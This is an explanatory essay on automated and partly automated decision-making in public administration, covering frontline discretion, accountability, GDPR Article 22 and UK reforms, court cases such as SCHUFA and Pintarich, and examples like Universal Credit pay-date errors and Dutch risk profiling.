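# Automated decisions and automated support in public administration: how shared decisions blur human accountability

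## Frontline officials, discretion and public accountability

Much of public administration consists of decisions about individual people. A tax office works out what a household owes, a municipality grants or refuses a building permit, and a benefits agency judges whether an applicant is fit to work. Until the 1960s, officials (the public employees who handle individual cases and sign or issue the decisions) did nearly all of this by hand. Public bodies have since moved much of it into software. Some systems issue the decision without anyone reading the file. Others give the official an output, such as a score, warning flag, recommendation or draft, and the official then decides.

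Public bodies often defend these partly automated decisions by saying that a human remains in charge and can answer for the result. The value of that assurance depends on how much discretion frontline officials have in the first place and on what it takes to hold them to account. Scholars of public administration were debating both discretion and accountability before computers had much effect on either.

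### Discretion under pressure

The political scientist Michael Lipsky outlined the standard account of frontline work in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it in a book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucracies include schools, police forces, welfare departments, lower courts and legal aid offices, whose staff deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. Lipsky's central claim was that these employees' choices and habits together make up the policy citizens actually receive, whatever the legislature intended.

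He doubted that any reformer could remove discretion from such jobs. Many situations are too complicated for instructions; a police officer cannot carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Others call for a response to the particular person. The public wants judges to sentence consistently, for example, but also to consider unusual circumstances. Discretion also improves the service's standing, because it supports officials' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that officials can help them. More rules do not reliably reduce discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff had to choose which ones to apply.

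Officials make these choices in a hurry. In one court that heard both felonies and misdemeanours, an observer found that 72 per cent of cases took a minute or less. Lipsky expected hiring more people to help less than hoped, because demand for a free public service tends to rise until it meets the supply. He compared the problem to the Long Island Expressway, where every added lane shortened the drive to New York until enough new drivers arrived to jam the road again. After cities introduced the 911 emergency number, calls rose so much that New York at one point ran a campaign asking people to use it less. Even a real increase in staff tends to reduce each worker's load only slightly. For example, one extra teacher in a school of 300 pupils brings the average class from thirty to twenty-seven.

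Officials ration services, usually without refusing anybody outright. A New York welfare office shut its doors at noon because its staff could process no more Medicaid applicants that day. The city also asked applicants for more documents and answers, which cut the acceptance rate for new welfare cases at seven centres by 17 per cent. Delay has a similar effect. In one legal services programme, about 40 per cent of eligible clients given an appointment for the following week did not keep it.

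Officials also simplify their work by sorting people into types and treating them accordingly. When managers at one employment office began to judge counsellors by their rate of successful placements, the counsellors put more effort into applicants who were easy to place. Giving less help to hard cases became the policy, though nobody in authority had decided that it should. Whether a routine has official approval makes little difference to the people it affects. If one legal aid office takes only emergencies because of a written rule, and another does so out of its lawyers' private habit, the public gets the same service from both.

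*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) supports the link between scarcity and discretion. It models a caseworker who follows a default rule but can depart from it a limited number of times. The best strategy is to depart only when the gain in the present case exceeds the value of saving that departure for a later one. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers departed from the default more often when people moving out had freed places, and less often when programmes were congested. The researchers had to infer the default from past assignments, so they measured departures from a pattern and could not observe how caseworkers treat a recommendation on a screen.

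Officials do not always want the discretion they have. Lipsky noticed that staff under strain tell clients "It's the law" and refuse exceptions they could make, which shields them from clients' demands and from their own sense of falling short. He did not think software could relieve them of this burden, because human services need judgement for which machines "cannot substitute". That view now looks wrong for one large class of public bodies.

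### From the street to the screen to the system

That class consists of the agencies that issue standard decisions in enormous numbers, on taxes, benefits and traffic fines. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how these agencies changed in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020), which begins with Dutch offices where officials often knew the applicant personally and worked with few detailed rules and hardly any outside checks. The results were sometimes poor. For example, women students received a smaller grant because officials assumed that they could sew their own clothes.

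At first officials used computers only to type up their decisions. Later the software supplied standard paragraphs of reasoning, and then the decision logic. The official became a screen-level bureaucrat, who enters forms, checks what comes back, and has discretion mostly over how to read a form and what to type in. In a system-level bureaucracy that job largely disappears as well. Citizens and other agencies supply the data, and the software issues the decision. The people who matter most are those who build and maintain the software, whom Zouridis and colleagues call "the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never see an individual case".

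By the mid-2010s, automated decisions were ordinary practice in the Netherlands. Computers decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90 per cent of the 11 million income tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled the rest, mainly cases that the software had flagged as a possible fraud risk or that had a foreign element. The programmed rules therefore also determined which cases officials saw.

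The 2020 account adds that the systems now form chains. For example, a municipality registers a birth, the benefits agency uses the record to prepare a child benefit application, and its decision prompts a separate body to start work on a means-tested supplement. Mistakes along such a chain can be awkward to correct; in some systems staff cannot delete a retracted decision and can only attach a note saying that it is wrong. The account also describes how discretion has spread among technical staff. Small teams of developers keep proposing new applications and links, and data analysts search the records for patterns that suggest fraud or error. Ministers and senior managers formally authorise what these people produce. In the two Dutch agencies, however, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the administrative process around them, which raises the question of what exactly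 the managers were authorising.

Zouridis and colleagues limit their claim to large agencies of this sort and do not extend it to police, social work, schools or courts, where an official still meets the person or at least reads the file. Researchers disagree most about these settings, where cases involve both an official and software.

### Curtailed or enabled?

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), Aurélien Buffat named the two views of how technology affects frontline discretion. According to the curtailment thesis, technology reduces or removes discretion because programmed rules take over steps that officials used to perform. According to the enablement thesis, technology is one influence among several, alongside the organisation and the nature of the work, and it gives officials and citizens new resources to act with.

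De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested curtailment directly by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Of these, 82 used a system that turned their observations into a verdict on the business they had visited, and they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The users felt they had somewhat less discretion than their colleagues, but the difference was small, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about seven times in a hundred. They also reported a more legalistic style of enforcement and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, gave more weight to the views of others, such as fellow inspectors. Lower perceived discretion did not explain either difference.

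This is weak evidence that the software curtails discretion. The survey compared users with non-users at a single point in time, and it measured discretion with one question, about whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness, which is not directly about the software. De Boer and Raaphorst report no evidence for curtailment in their abstract but describe the same result as evidence for it in their conclusion.

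A study of Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, supports the case for enablement, the view that automation can help officials exercise discretion. Trelleborg was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, using software that carries out routine steps in a caseworker's place. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, concluded that the change had a positive effect on officials' discretionary practice, mainly in its ethical, democratic and professional aspects. Applicants also received an answer within days. But the researchers drew their conclusion from eleven interviews with local politicians, managers and caseworkers, several of whom had a stake in the project's success, and they interviewed no applicants.

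An earlier review of 44 articles, which Zinner Henriksen wrote with Peter André Busch in 2018, does not fully support either camp. Busch and Henriksen found that computerised routines can strengthen ethical and democratic values, such as uniform treatment, while weakening professional and relational ones, such as officials' ability to respond to the person in front of them. They also found that context matters a great deal. Tax rules are far easier to turn into code than the work of a hospital or a school.

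The two theses disagree partly about what to count. Both can be true of the same official, who may lose choices at the moment of decision but gain time and information for the work around it. A third possibility, which seems more troubling, comes from a study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), reported by Zouridis and colleagues. It found that officials in system-level bureaucracies kept their room to interpret and choose, but that the technology concealed it. Officials had once discussed their cases with legal advisers, policymakers and managers, but work instructions and management reports replaced those conversations. If Jorna and Wagenaar are right, officials still have discretion, but fewer people are in a position to ask about it.

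### What holding someone to account involves

In politics, "accountability" can mean almost any sort of good government. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call that official to account. The second sense is the relevant one for shared decisions, and Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

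When an applicant challenges the refusal of a disability benefit in court, the agency has to set out the facts and rules behind the refusal. The judge can then ask whether the medical evidence was up to date, or why the official gave one report more weight than another. The judge may uphold the refusal or overturn it, and a manager may discipline the official or change the procedure. Bovens insists on this last stage because the possibility of consequences, though they need not follow in every case, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen, for example, often cannot punish anyone, but a parliament can act on what they find. Transparency alone, such as publishing an agency's source code, does not meet the definition because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the agency's conduct.

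Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. Causal responsibility concerns what produced an outcome. An out-of-date record may cause a wrongful refusal, but it cannot be called on to explain the decision. Establishing causes is still part of accountability, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes in it "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Blame is a judgement against someone. Newspapers can blame an official who never had a chance to explain, and a forum can hear a full explanation and approve of it. Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. It is only one of many possible consequences, and an agency can pay damages without anyone inside it explaining how the decision was made.

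Frontline officials were hard to hold to account long before automation. Lipsky thought it "virtually impossible" where they had a great deal of discretion, at least for the quality of their work. He used a broader definition, counting officials as accountable if they will probably respond to legitimate authority, but his reasons also apply to the narrower one. Officials decide in private, are usually management's main source of information about what they did, and keep sketchy, defensive records. Attempts to tighten control could make matters worse. Under President Nixon, the federal government audited welfare staff for wrongly accepting applicants but not for wrongly rejecting them, which gave staff a reason to turn people away. Software should be judged against this baseline. A system that records every input and step could make some decisions easier to explain than when the reasons existed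 only in an official's head.

### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. A single refused benefit involves the legislators who passed the rule, the lawyers who interpreted it, the manager who set the caseload and the official who signed the letter.

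Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility. One places it on the person at the top of the hierarchy, who may have known nothing about the matter and had no means of preventing it. The other spreads it across the whole organisation, which ignores large differences in what people did. He preferred to judge each person separately, asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

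Many people can share in an administrative decision without any computers, but partial automation adds developers, data analysts, the agencies that supply the records and often a private contractor, most of whom never hear of the case. It can also give each of them a better excuse. A developer can say that they did not know the applicant, and an official can say that they did not know how the software reached its output. An official with automation bias, a tendency to follow an output despite available evidence that it is wrong, may be unable to give a court any reason for the decision beyond the output itself. Some philosophers go further and argue that such arrangements can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

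A well-kept digital record may, however, improve on the private judgements and defensive files that Lipsky described. Does adding a system to a human decision make it harder for the people involved to explain what they did, for a forum to question them, and for someone who could have acted differently to face consequences?

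## What counts as a fully or partly automated decision

A benefits agency that refuses an application has usually collected facts about the applicant, assessed them, applied a rule, chosen an outcome and sent a letter. If the applicant objects, the agency also has to review what it did. Software can perform any of these steps and leave the rest to officials, so it is often hard to say whether the decision as a whole was automated. Yet some of the applicant's legal rights in Europe and Britain depend on the answer.

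### The steps of one decision

For an invented means-tested disability allowance, the work might divide like this:

| Step | What software can do | What an official may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect facts | Copy income from tax records and household members from the population register | Ask the applicant about anything the records lack |
| Assess facts | Score the chance that a declaration is false, or summarise medical reports | Decide which medical report to believe |
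| Apply the rule | Calculate the entitlement | Decide whether an unclear term covers the case |
| Choose the outcome | Recommend or issue a grant, a refusal or an investigation | Make an exception for hardship |
| Notify | Assemble a letter from standard paragraphs and send it | Read the letter and correct it |
| Review | Recalculate with corrected data, or reject late objections | Hear the applicant and reconsider |

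An agency can combine the two columns in almost any way. An official might interview the applicant and weigh the medical reports before software calculates the amount and sends the letter. Or software might gather the records and mark some applications as suspicious, and an official then decides what to do about those. Both are partly automated decisions, in which a system performs some steps and an official performs or approves others. But an official who interviews every applicant influences all the later steps, while one who handles only the marked applications never sees the rest. Triage, which sorts cases by how much human examination they receive, if any, therefore matters even where an official settles every difficult case. Even an official with full authority over the outcome and a legal duty to inquire into the facts may have little to go on except the records the software collected.

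Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who worked on the design of systems such as air traffic control, offered a way to describe such mixtures in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. These correspond roughly to the first five steps in the table, if applying the rule and choosing the outcome both count as selection. Their model doesn't include review.

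A designer can set each kind of work at its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for selection. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and may or may not inform the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person. In a benefits office, a refusal that the computer recommends and an official must approve is at level 5. A refusal letter that goes out at midnight unless somebody stops it is at level 6.

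The scale describes how a system is designed, not how people use it. An official at level 5 who approves two hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening a file contributes about as much as an official at level 10. Much of the legal argument is about officials who approve decisions in this way.

### Prohibition or safeguards

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit plainly has such an effect. In a 2023 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it (Noguera, *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*). The prohibition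 does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Public bodies mostly rely on legal authorisation to make fully automated decisions. A legislature can let a tax office issue assessments without human involvement, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that may justify such a law. The law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 specifies them only for decisions based on a contract or consent, where people can obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

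The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The bigger change is that the law now generally allows such decisions with safeguards, whereas it used to prohibit them with exceptions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, explained this change in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). An organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain where the decision uses sensitive information such as health data, as a decision about a disability benefit normally would.

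The *Data Protection Act 2018* now contains parallel rules for law enforcement, but they cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can also withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Ministers may declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and Article 22D gives them a matching power over other decisions. The government is a large user of automated systems, so it can propose what counts as human involvement in its own decisions, though Parliament has to approve the regulations.

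The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital law. The draft would have turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement that such decisions are allowed under specific conditions. It would also have loosened the exception for contracts. At present, an available and equally effective human alternative can count against a claim that automation was necessary, as Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Under the proposal, a possible human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim.

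National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early Council text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions but put a version of the contract change in the preamble. The Council's draft mandate from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that clarification.

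EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has settled its own position. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's data protection and electronic privacy provisions for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament, and on 17 November Turki described the package as still under discussion in Parliament. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now. The contract amendment would matter less to a benefits agency than to a company, because the agency seldom has a contract with the people it decides about.

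### How much involvement is enough

Both the EU and the UK rules apply only to solely automated decisions. An organisation that can show enough human involvement falls outside them, so their reach depends heavily on how much involvement counts as enough.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a recruitment report by the ICO, the British regulator, sets out a test for such involvement. A person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count. The people who designed or configured the system do not count either, because they finished their work long before the case arose.

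On 31 March, the ICO opened a consultation on fuller guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which was still in draft in June. The guidance is also meant to inform a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body is now responsible for finishing both the guidance and the code.

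The recruitment report describes an employer whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's score and answers, and has been trained to review them all. In practice, the manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked to reject each one. The decisions about successful candidates in the same round may well have had meaningful human involvement.

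Employers are not public bodies, but a benefits office with a backlog could easily work this way. An individual claimant could not then learn which kind of decision they had received from a general description of the office's procedure, even an accurate one.

A Dutch case adds a requirement that is only implicit in the British wording. Four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, Turki reports, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. The company had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Together with the British test, the ruling suggests that meaningful human involvement requires a person with the authority, information, competence and opportunity to change the outcome. An organisation can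 supply authority and competence through job descriptions and training, but information and opportunity depend on what the official can see and how many cases are waiting.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice's 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She then asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her. It told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

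SCHUFA's position reflected a common belief among companies, described by Noguera, that Article 22 did not apply if a human took the final step. The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

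The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone took the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information. The bank could not supply it either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The court did not specify how strongly a recipient must draw on a score. The finding about the banks also concerned only low scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone below a threshold but carefully examine people above it, which resembles the employer's treatment of red and green candidates.

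It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to public bodies, because it refers to credit agencies and contracts. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), expects it to affect every situation in which one body, public or private, uses a score produced by another. The Court's reasoning would fit a tax authority that sends fraud scores to a municipality, if the municipality stopped a benefit almost every time the score was high. The municipality could not explain the score, and the tax authority could say that it had not made the decision.

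The Court's reasoning fits less well where one agency both calculates the score and acts on it. That agency has all the information, so the gap the Court described does not arise, although the score may still determine the outcome. In either situation, the public body would probably need a law authorising both the scoring and the final decision. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany had such a law even for credit scores, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

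Genicot also points out that the same score can be a decision for a recipient who treats it as conclusive but only information for one who weighs it alongside other evidence. This creates a practical difficulty, because the body that produces the score has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how recipients will use the score. One solution he considers is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision.

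Before the judgment, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had examined such problems in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They studied multi-stage profiling, in which several automated and human steps together determine what happens to a person, and identified five complications for Article 22. One is selective automation, where officials examine most cases properly but leave a particular group to the software. Another is that it is unclear which step is the decision. A third is how to judge whether a decision has significant effects. If an agency scores every claimant for fraud and investigates one in a hundred, it is unclear whether it has taken a significant decision about all of them or only about the people it investigated.

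Binns and Veale also pointed out that software can rule out an outcome before any official is involved. If it offers a caseworker three training courses for an unemployed client, the caseworker's free choice among them does not help a client who needed a fourth. Lawyers who concentrate on the final step may overlook the importance of earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems. The SCHUFA judgment answered their question about which stage counts as the decision, but only for cases in which one organisation produces a score and another nearly always follows it.

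### When a letter is not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter from the tax office contained a decision at all. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014, he received a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which, according to the letter, included the interest. He paid it, but the tax office later told him he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest. An official had entered information into a template system that generated the letter, and had not read it before it went out.

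Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion to forgo the interest, but no official had reached that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must change as technology changes how agencies make decisions, and that an agency should not be able to disown something it issued as a decision by pointing to what its official was thinking.

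Under the majority's test, the less thought an official gives a letter, the more easily the agency can disown it. The test could also harm people refused by software, because courts can often review a refusal only if it counts as a decision. Some Australian statutes, including in social security, avoid the problem by treating a computer program's decision as the official's own, so the ruling does not apply to every automated system.

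### What a label is worth

These rules give organisations a reason to describe their software as decision support, that is, a system intended to inform an official who remains free to decide otherwise. An organisation that does so can avoid the four safeguards in Britain and a prohibition in the EU.

In a survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. Its own recruitment findings weaken that inference, because most of the employers it spoke to also believed they were using decision support, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated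 decisions.

The assessment gives no comparable percentage for public bodies. It describes automated decision-making as extensive in government and reports more than 100 tools on the official transparency register in November 2025, for uses such as scoring Universal Credit claims for risk and choosing tax investigations. But departments must register any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with public effect or deals directly with the public, so the number of registered tools does not show how many make decisions without human involvement.

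A nominal human check can leave a claimant worse off than no check. A claimant refused by software alone can demand that a person review the case. But if an official clicked "approve" on the refusal without reading the file, the agency can reply that a person has already reviewed it. The British reform may reduce the temptation to mislabel automated decisions as human ones, since full automation no longer makes most systems unlawful. Other rules depend less on the distinction between full and partial automation. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers systems that assist officials, and the EU AI Act classifies systems largely by their purpose.

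US federal agencies use a different test. Under a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies using high-impact AI must meet minimum safeguards, including an impact assessment, staff training and an opportunity to appeal. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security of using the phrase "a principal basis" to keep immigration enforcement tools out of the category. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity.

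According to Froude, the department reasons that staff review the outputs and do not rely on them fully when they act. One of the disputed systems is a surveillance tower on the border that detects people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents to likely people. In its inventory of AI systems, the department argues that the software "merely alerts to the presence" of things it has learned to recognise. This argument has some merit, because an alert does not establish who a person is or whether they have broken the law, and an agent still has to find out. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the tower acquires and analyses information and leaves the choice of action to a human.

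Froude replies that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, so the output always forms part of the basis for what they do next. This goes too far as a general argument, because a telephone tip also influences the agent who hears it, but that influence alone does not make the tip a principal basis for an arrest. Froude's point about the tower is stronger. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so they go where the software issues alerts, and they cannot correct it when it fails to flag something. The software therefore largely determines whom they meet, although they may use their own judgement about each person.

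## How decision rules are written by hand or learned from data

Before software can stop a payment or send an agent to a stretch of border, somebody has to set the rule it follows. People can write the rule by hand, based on a statute or their own ideas about who is likely to break the law, or a program can derive it from records of past cases. Both methods have led to national scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple written formula, and the Dutch childcare benefits authority used a model trained on earlier files.

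Many agencies combine hand-written rules with learned models. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) examines four areas of Danish administration. One is property valuation, which involves about 1.7 million decisions a year and uses both methods. In three of the four areas, software made 70 to 80 per cent of decisions without an official and passed the rest to staff. A property owner who disputes a valuation may therefore be objecting to a hand-written rule, the learned model or both.

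### From statute to code

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, uses hand-written rules to adjust payments for earnings. In 2012, Parliament required the Department for Work and Pensions to deduct an amount for a claimant's earnings, "calculated in the prescribed manner", and left ministers to set the method in regulations. Under those regulations, some claimants can earn a certain sum each month, called the work allowance, before their benefit falls. It then falls by a fixed share, called the taper, of each extra pound they earn.

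Somebody then has to interpret the regulations. A programmer cannot code "earned income in respect of an assessment period" without knowing which payments belong to which month. Analysts can set out the chosen interpretation as a decision table, which matches each combination of conditions with a result. For the work allowance of a single claimant in April 2020, it would look like this:

| Has a child, or limited capability for work? | Award includes housing costs? | Monthly work allowance |
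|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | None |
| Yes | No | £512 |
| Yes | Yes | £292 |

A programmer turns each row into an instruction. Testers then run made-up claimants through the program and compare the results with answers worked out separately. They will notice if the programmer typed £529 for £292. They will probably miss a mistaken interpretation, because they use the same interpretation to work out the expected answers. They will also miss any situation nobody thought to include.

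### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit measures earnings over monthly periods that start from the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, applied on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. Whenever a month ended on a weekend, her pay arrived early and fell into the previous period. The software then counted two wages in one period and none in the next.

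One might expect this to even out. But a claimant gets only one work allowance in the double month, and has no wages to set the allowance against in the empty one. Consider an invented claimant who earns £1,200 a month, with an allowance of £400 and a taper of 55 per cent:

- In a normal month, the benefit falls by 55 per cent of £800, which is £440. Over two normal months it falls by £880.
- In a double month, it falls by 55 per cent of £2,000, which is £1,100. In the empty month it does not fall at all.

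The claimant loses £220 because a payday moved by a day or two. Johnson lost about £121 each time, because in 2018 the taper was 63 per cent and her allowance was £192. Someone with her dates lost the allowance four times that year, or about £484 in total, which fits her own estimate of £500.

Johnson and three other mothers challenged the department, and the Court of Appeal ruled on their case in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). One of them, Katie Stewart, received monthly awards ranging from £219 to £1,418. Another, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion because two payments of the higher salary in one period would have wiped out her benefit.

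A lower court had held that the regulations already allowed the department to adjust for early paydays, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The regulations based the calculation on "the actual amounts received" in a period, and the judges accepted that this wording was meant to let a computer do the sum without an official's judgement. But they held that it was irrational for the department to refuse to add an exception. The department had argued that changing the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose replied that weekends and bank holidays are predictable. The department had also amended the regulations many times before "without fatally upsetting the computer".

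Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. That is fair, but on the court's reading the software applied the regulations correctly, so a tester who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the rule, which its drafters had kept simple so that a computer could follow it.

Nobody seems to have chosen this result. The court found no sign in the policy papers that anyone had raised the problem with the minister. One departmental witness appeared to assume that employers who paid early would still report the contractual payday, as the tax authority told them to in its guidance. Some employers evidently did not, and the guidance might not have helped people whose contracts specified the last *working* day. The error may have affected 85,000 claimants.

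Even an official who understood exactly what had happened to Johnson would have had no lawful way to correct her award. The regulations let the department replace an employer's figures if they were late or wrong, but these figures were accurate.

However, because the rule treated everyone with the same dates alike, four claimants could show a fault that affected thousands, and one amendment could address it. In October 2020, a Department for Work and Pensions minister introduced regulations that let the department move a payment into a different period. Past awards took longer to resolve. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a tribunal set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to remake them.

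### Tools that simply apply the law

Other rule-based tools leave the final decision to an official. One Dutch municipality uses a program called Avola to advise caseworkers on whether applicants qualify for welfare. Avola's designers translated the legislation into rules, and legal experts checked the translation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines what the municipality had published about Avola and maps how it might fail.

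In one of their scenarios, Avola gives the wrong advice because a population record is out of date. The caseworker approves it, believing that a tool which "implements the law" cannot have the biases of a system trained on data. The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers, who worked with municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups, did not observe caseworkers. The belief is understandable, but it overlooks the choices made in translating a statute, such as how to read an unclear term or what to do about a missing record.

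The municipality had little evidence to justify such confidence. Its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights mentioned "legal tests" before release but did not describe them. When asked how it measured errors, the municipality said that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". It had not tracked them, so it had no good basis for calling them marginal.

Hand-written rules do not have to come from a statute. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used three criteria to decide which students to check for improper grants. Students got a higher risk score if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, describe how this apparently neutral rule disadvantaged students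 with a non-European migration background. The agency scored more than 350,000 students, and the problem went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

This rule codified its writers' suspicion about who cheats, and Holstege and colleagues note that it lacked justification. Anyone at the agency could have understood the three criteria in a minute, but seeing their effect required data on students' backgrounds. European privacy law restricts such data, so the original auditors had to rely on group totals from the national statistics office.

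### From past cases to a score

A rule learned from data also begins with human choices, as was the case with Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam started designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation.

Designers first choose a label, which is what the model should predict. For Amsterdam's Smart Check, the label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff could interpret this subjectively. Designers then gather training records, in this case 3,400 past investigations. They also select features, the facts about each case that the model may use. Smart Check had 15, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes.

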